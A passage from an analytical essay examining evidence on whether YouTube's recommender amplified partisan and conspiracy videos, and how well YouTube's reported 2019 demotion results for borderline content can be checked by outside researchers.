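The lack of a baseline is the best reason to doubt that Chaslot's data prove amplification. But the finding that YouTube recommended mostly pro-Trump videos to his crawler doesn't depend on a baseline, and it might matter more to someone worried about what undecided voters saw.

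### Viewer interest

YouTube's main defence was that recommendations reflect what people want. More searches for Trump would not by themselves explain why the videos favoured him. The defence therefore depends on his supporters having wanted more partisan videos than Clinton's supporters did, or having watched them for longer.

Research on later years gives the general argument some support. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist* (2022) tracked what real Americans watched in 2020 and found that those who saw extremist channels were mostly resentful people who sought them out. If recommendations were drawing people in, one would expect radical videos to become more common as a viewing session went on, but the University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* describes a study that found the opposite. Viewing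 records can't settle the matter, though, because they leave out what YouTube recommended and what people would have watched without those recommendations.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the two. They took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and chose 125 people for the main experiment, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person they set up four bots with their own accounts:

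1. All four bots watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about each.
2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three stopped imitating the person and followed recommendations. One always took the top "Up next" video, another picked at random from the list beside the video, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

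The researchers scored how partisan each bot's videos were, then subtracted the recommendation-following bot's score from that of the bot that copied the person. A positive difference means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The difference was positive under all three rules. It was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers, so the recommender had a moderating effect on those viewers.

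In a second experiment, bots with far-right viewing histories switched to watching what a centrist had watched. After 30 to 40 videos, far-right suggestions had largely disappeared from the list beside the video, though a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

This is the strongest evidence for YouTube's account of its recommender, but it only covers early 2023. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period after YouTube's 2019 changes, and say that as far as they know it is impossible to recreate the earlier system. The real people in the study had also been using YouTube with its recommendations switched on, so some of the videos they "chose" were ones it had suggested. The experiment compares choosing for oneself with following the recommender, so it doesn't show how viewing would differ if YouTube had no recommender. A system can also moderate the viewing of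 people on the far right while still favouring one candidate among everybody else.

A recommender can reflect demand and amplify it at the same time. For example, 60 of every 100 people who search for the election might prefer to watch a pro-Trump video and 40 a pro-Clinton one. If the recommender has no other information about them and only one "Up next" slot to fill, its best guess for each person is the pro-Trump video. It would then recommend that video to all 100 people, even though its estimate of their preferences is correct and its code has no political bias.

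A real list has many slots and mixes in other signals, so the effect would be less stark. But the example also supports YouTube's objection about personalisation better than the company's own argument did. If the recommender had people's viewing histories, it could offer the 40 what they preferred, so a crawler without a history may exaggerate the tilt that most viewers saw.

The effect can reinforce itself over time. When supporters watch a video to the end, the recommender shows it to more people, some of whom had no strong preference but watch it because it was recommended. The recommender counts their viewing as further evidence of interest. Meanwhile, creators notice which videos do well and make more like them, which gives the recommender more similar videos to recommend. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2026) addresses this last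 step, treating extremism as a product of what people watch and what creators produce, both under incentives set by the platform, and not only of what an algorithm recommends.

YouTube was therefore justified in saying that demand matters, but not in treating demand as an alternative to bias in the results. The company could have measured the recommender's effect, in a way nobody outside it could, by turning recommendations off for a random group of viewers in 2016 and comparing the election videos they watched with those everyone else watched.

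## What did YouTube change in 2019, and can its results be checked?

A year after defending its recommendations as a reflection of viewers' interest, YouTube decided to recommend some videos less even if viewers were interested in them. The change, announced on 25 January 2019, would apply to borderline content and "content that could misinform users in harmful ways". YouTube's three examples were videos that promote a phony miracle cure for a serious illness, claim the earth is flat, or make blatantly false claims about historic events such as 9/11.

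The company said the change would apply to less than 1% of the content on YouTube, which is a share of uploads rather than viewing. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published that December, said that borderline content made up "a fraction of 1%" of viewing in the United States, and that meditation videos had more daily watch time than borderline content and harmful misinformation combined. But such an average can hide heavy viewing by a small group.

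The videos stayed on the site and in search results, and YouTube might still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. The change began with a very small set of videos in the United States. By December it had reached the UK, Ireland, South Africa and other English-language countries, and YouTube was starting to extend it to Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. The company's policy page says that by March 2021 the change covered every market where YouTube operates.

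### How human judgements train the classifier

YouTube can't have people watch everything, so it uses their judgements of some videos to train a classifier, a program that sorts the rest. It works roughly like this:

1. Evaluators from outside the company assess a video using public guidelines. Among other things, they judge whether it promotes unsubstantiated conspiracy theories or verifiably inaccurate information.
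2. Each video gets up to nine opinions. Some subjects require certified experts, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments.
3. Machine learning models learn from the evaluators' consensus.
4. The models go through hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, looking for borderline content.
5. The recommender holds back the videos that the models classify as borderline. In January 2022, YouTube said it did not "proactively" recommend such a video to anyone who had not subscribed to the channel.

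YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* explains that a separate group of reviewers enforces the site's rules, so the evaluators do not decide what YouTube removes. The evaluators use the same guidelines that Google uses for search results, which are more than 160 pages long.

When the technology site Gizmodo asked how YouTube defined borderline content, a spokesperson replied, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies", and said the company relied on the evaluators. The evaluators do make the individual ratings, but YouTube chose their guidelines and built the system that applies the ratings to all other videos. Anyone can read the guidelines, but they don't show which videos the classifier demotes or how often it makes mistakes.

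YouTube also seems to have used the "borderline" label more directly. In April 2019 it classified the videos of Tommy Robinson, a British far-right activist, as borderline, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Expands New “Borderline Content”-Hunting Algorithm To The U.K* (2019). It then removed them from search results and barred him from livestreaming. These measures were harsher than any in the January announcement, which said borderline videos could still appear in search.

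### The reported falls of 50% and 70%

YouTube published its first result on 5 June 2019. In *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, it reported that watch time of this type of content from recommendations had dropped by over 50% in the United States. In an almost identical post on its Indian blog, Google reported a drop of over 50% in *views* from recommendations instead, and a spokesperson also gave the figure in views in August.

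Both versions could be true, but one doesn't follow from the other. Suppose recommendations led to 1,000 views of ten minutes each in January, and 450 views of twelve minutes each in June. Views would have fallen by 55%, but watch time would have fallen by 46%, from 10,000 minutes to 5,400.

The December post raised the figure to 70% and defined it more carefully. The figure covers watch time in the United States that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. YouTube compared the average for the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level when it first acted in January, for which it did not give exact dates.

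The 70% fall covers only viewing that came through these recommendations, so Americans' total viewing of borderline content could have fallen by less. If they had watched 100 hours of it in January, 40 of them through these recommendations, a 70% fall would reduce the 40 hours to 12. If the other 60 hours, from searches, subscriptions and links on other sites, stayed the same, total viewing would have fallen by only 28%. YouTube published neither the total nor the share that came from recommendations. The Indian news site Firstpost noted at the time that YouTube had also not revealed how many such videos it recommended before and after the change.

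Demotion may not account for the whole fall either. In the June post, YouTube also tightened its hate speech rules and said it would remove videos denying that the Holocaust or the Sandy Hook school shooting took place. Tubefilter had listed both kinds of denial among the new classifier's targets. A deleted video gets no watch time, so deletions could have contributed to the 70% fall, depending on how YouTube counted them.

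A more basic problem is that the measured fall depends on which videos are counted as borderline. If YouTube used its own classifier, any borderline video the classifier missed would have been neither demoted nor counted. Suppose recommendations produced 150 hours of borderline viewing in January and the classifier recognised 100 of them. If demotion cut those 100 hours to 30 and left the other 50 unchanged, YouTube would measure a fall of 70%, but the real fall, from 150 hours to 80, would be 47%. Outsiders could check for this with a list of the videos, but YouTube did not publish one.

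YouTube's later figures are harder to interpret. In February 2022 Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, gave a figure of "significantly below 1%". Tubefilter (2022) understood this as the share of views *of borderline content* that came from recommendations, which would mean that almost none of those views did. Mohan more likely meant borderline videos' share of some much larger total. On its policy page, YouTube gives a goal of keeping views of "non-subscribed, recommended borderline content below 0.5%", but doesn't say 0.5% of what. If it means 0.5% of all views, YouTube may have met the goal before it changed anything, because borderline content was already a fraction of 1% of American viewing in 2019.

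In 2019 the Mozilla Foundation called on YouTube to let outside researchers verify the 50% figure, but got no substantive answer. At a Senate hearing in April 2021, YouTube's Alexandra Veitch would not commit to sharing how often the site recommends videos that break its rules. That month YouTube began publishing the share of all views that go to rule-breaking videos. That figure excludes borderline videos, which by definition do not break the rules.

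### Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid's measurements

The most direct outside check is *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020). Faddoul and Farid were at the University of California, Berkeley. Chaslot was not a neutral judge of YouTube, but the paper largely supports the company's claim that it had reduced recommendations of such videos, which makes the finding more credible.

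The researchers began with 250 of the most subscribed English-language channels and followed recommendations from them until they had 12,000 channels, from which they picked 1,146 news and information channels. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their program opened each channel's latest video and recorded the first 20 recommendations. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos each day, and analysed more than 8 million recommendations in all. Unlike most studies of the 2019 change, theirs has measurements from before and after it.

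To find conspiracy videos they trained a classifier of their own on about 1,100 examples. It reads a video's title, description, tags, transcript and comments, and estimates the probability that the video is conspiratorial. When the researchers tested it on 340 other videos, 78% of those it flagged were conspiracy videos, and it found 86% of the conspiracy videos in the set. They then calculated a "raw frequency":

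raw frequency = sum of (recommendations × probability) for flagged videos ÷ all recommendations

The calculation excludes any video with a probability below 0.5. Suppose that, out of 100 recommendations, five lead to videos with a probability of 0.9, five to videos with a probability of 0.6, and the rest to videos below 0.5. The raw frequency is (4.5 + 3) ÷ 100, or 7.5%. The "weighted" frequency gives more importance to recommendations shown beside videos with many views, because more people see those recommendations.

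The raw frequency of conspiracy recommendations peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018, and the weighted frequency at about 6%. The recommendations fell steadily from April 2019, and the raw frequency briefly reached 3% at the beginning of June, when YouTube announced its 50% drop. They then increased somewhat. By early 2020 the weighted frequency was only 40% lower than when YouTube first announced its measures.

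Faddoul and colleagues call YouTube's figures "mostly consistent" with their own, although their 40% is much less than YouTube's 70%. The gap may partly reflect different measures, since YouTube counted the time people spent on borderline videos, while the researchers counted how often it recommended conspiracy videos alongside news and information. But the trends after June also seem to differ. YouTube's reported improvement went from "over 50%" to 70%, while the researchers' weighted frequency was rising again. That frequency had started from a high point in the winter. If borderline viewing was also unusually high then, comparing the autumn with January would make YouTube's improvement look larger than a comparison with a more normal month.

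YouTube seems to have acted on some channels and subjects much more than others. Ten channels supplied more than 20% of conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. The researchers found few recommendations of videos about flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the subjects YouTube had named. In early 2020 they found no recommended conspiracy videos about the coronavirus, although many existed on the site. YouTube kept recommending videos about QAnon, aliens and religious prophecies.

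Meanwhile five channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% of conspiracy recommendations to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues suspect that YouTube had exempted these channels from scrutiny. Or their classifier may have been wrong about some of the videos. Comments account for 64% of its score, so it might label an ordinary documentary about the pyramids as a conspiracy video if enough believers in ancient aliens had commented on it. The researchers acknowledge that it sometimes misclassifies videos that debunk conspiracies.

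They do not know why the recommendations recovered. They suggest that creators may have learned how to avoid demotion, that YouTube may have replaced manual work with automation, or that it may have relaxed its criteria because viewers were unhappy or less engaged. YouTube's internal records would show whether it had automated the work or relaxed its criteria.

Like Chaslot's earlier crawler, the program had no viewing history. In the first half of 2025, 77% of YouTube's daily users in the EU were signed in, according to YouTube's *Report September 2025* (2025), submitted under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. If the American figure was similar in 2019, most people's recommendations could have changed by more or less than the researchers measured.

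Chen and colleagues instead studied what real Americans watched in 2020, and reported that subscriptions and links on other sites were routes to extremist channels. The 2019 change deliberately left subscriptions alone and could do little about links on other sites. If recommendations to non-subscribers now matter little, that would be consistent with the demotion having worked. But the viewing data come from after the change, so they can't show whether recommendations mattered more before it.

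### Did the Guardian's report cause the change?

YouTube did not mention the Guardian, Chaslot or any other critic in its January announcement. It presented the change as the next in a series of improvements, after earlier ones that addressed clickbait and too many similar recommendations.

The announcement came a day after BuzzFeed published an investigation into the same problem. BuzzFeed had searched for "nancy pelosi speech" on an account with no history. The first video was a BBC News clip, and ten videos later YouTube was recommending QAnon conspiracy theories. Kelleher (2019) wrote in *Up Next*, an article for Fortune, that the announcement appeared to address BuzzFeed's concerns. The investigation may well have influenced the announcement's date or wording, but it is much less likely to have caused the policy, since YouTube could hardly have recruited evaluators and trained a classifier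 in a day.

The Guardian's report appeared almost a year before YouTube's 2019 changes, early enough to have influenced them, but so did the Wall Street Journal's investigation and Tufekci's essay. Politicians in Washington and London had also been asking about recommendations throughout the year. YouTube had begun to limit recommendations of supremacist videos in 2017, before any of this coverage, and says this reduced views of them by 80% on average. So by 2018 the company already had a model for its 2019 changes and might have made them without the Guardian's report.

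The policy also poorly matches the Guardian's main finding. A flattering video about Trump, or a harsh but accurate one about Clinton's emails, would count towards the six-to-one ratio without being borderline. The change could have affected false stories about Clinton's health, but YouTube did not promise to balance its recommendations between candidates. The policy better matches Chaslot's wider complaint that the recommender promoted conspiracy theories.

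The Guardian's report probably added to the pressure on YouTube, but there's no good evidence that the change depended on it. Internal documents showing when and why YouTube began the work would be much better evidence than the order of events.

The change weakens YouTube's 2018 defence, whoever prompted it. Faddoul and colleagues cite Mohan's 2019 claim that extreme content does not get more engagement. Even if he was right, YouTube still needed a separate classifier, so the recommender's ordinary signals were evidently not limiting such videos as much as the company wanted.

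### The policy and researchers' access in 2026

In February 2025 Amanda Storey, who ran trust and safety for Google in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs that Google is not a social network, "so we are optimising for quality and not for engagement" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, 2025). Her statement is hard to reconcile with YouTube's September 2025 EU report, which lists watch history, search history and likes among the main signals behind its recommendations. Storey spoke mostly about Google's search engine and told the MPs that she was "not a YouTube expert". The policy on borderline content did not come up.

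YouTube's policy page still described the demotion and the 0.5% goal in June 2025. The September report to the EU said that YouTube was still "curbing the spread" of harmful misinformation and using human evaluations to train its systems. By June 2026, YouTube was describing its approach more generally. It said that it considers a channel's reputation and quality when deciding "how, when, and to whom" to show its videos, and that it uses external evaluators. YouTube may well still demote borderline videos, but this description doesn't commit it to doing so.

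The EU's code explicitly covers reducing recommendations of misleading content as well as removing it. In the section on this, YouTube reported removing 4,060 videos in the EU for breaking its misinformation rules in the first half of 2025, 186 of which had more than 10,000 views. It gave no figure for videos it had demoted. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), which the Digital Services Act requires, similarly measures YouTube's success by the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos.

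Researchers can now obtain more data than Chaslot could. In an April 2026 letter to the committee, Google (2026) described two programmes that give academics access to YouTube data, one for eligible academics around the world and one for those at non-profit institutions in the EU. Storey had said that the company's tool for researchers supplies publicly visible information, such as view counts. That information does not include how often YouTube recommends each video, which is the figure Chaslot wanted.

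Even the public data have serious faults. For *Forgetful by Design?* (2025), Rieder, Padilla and Coromina ran eleven searches every week for six months through YouTube's interface for programs. Within 20 to 60 days, they could find far fewer videos from a given period, although the videos were still on the site. The same search also returned different videos at different times. They concluded that the search function was not adequate for robust academic research. Anyone who tried to list all the videos about an election a year after it, to use as a baseline, would miss many of them.

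The Digital Services Act may offer a better way to check YouTube's results. It lets approved researchers request unpublished platform data through a national regulator if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. They could ask how often YouTube recommended borderline videos to people in Germany or France, and which videos it counted as borderline. But the 50% and 70% figures are for the United States, so the law may not cover the records behind them.
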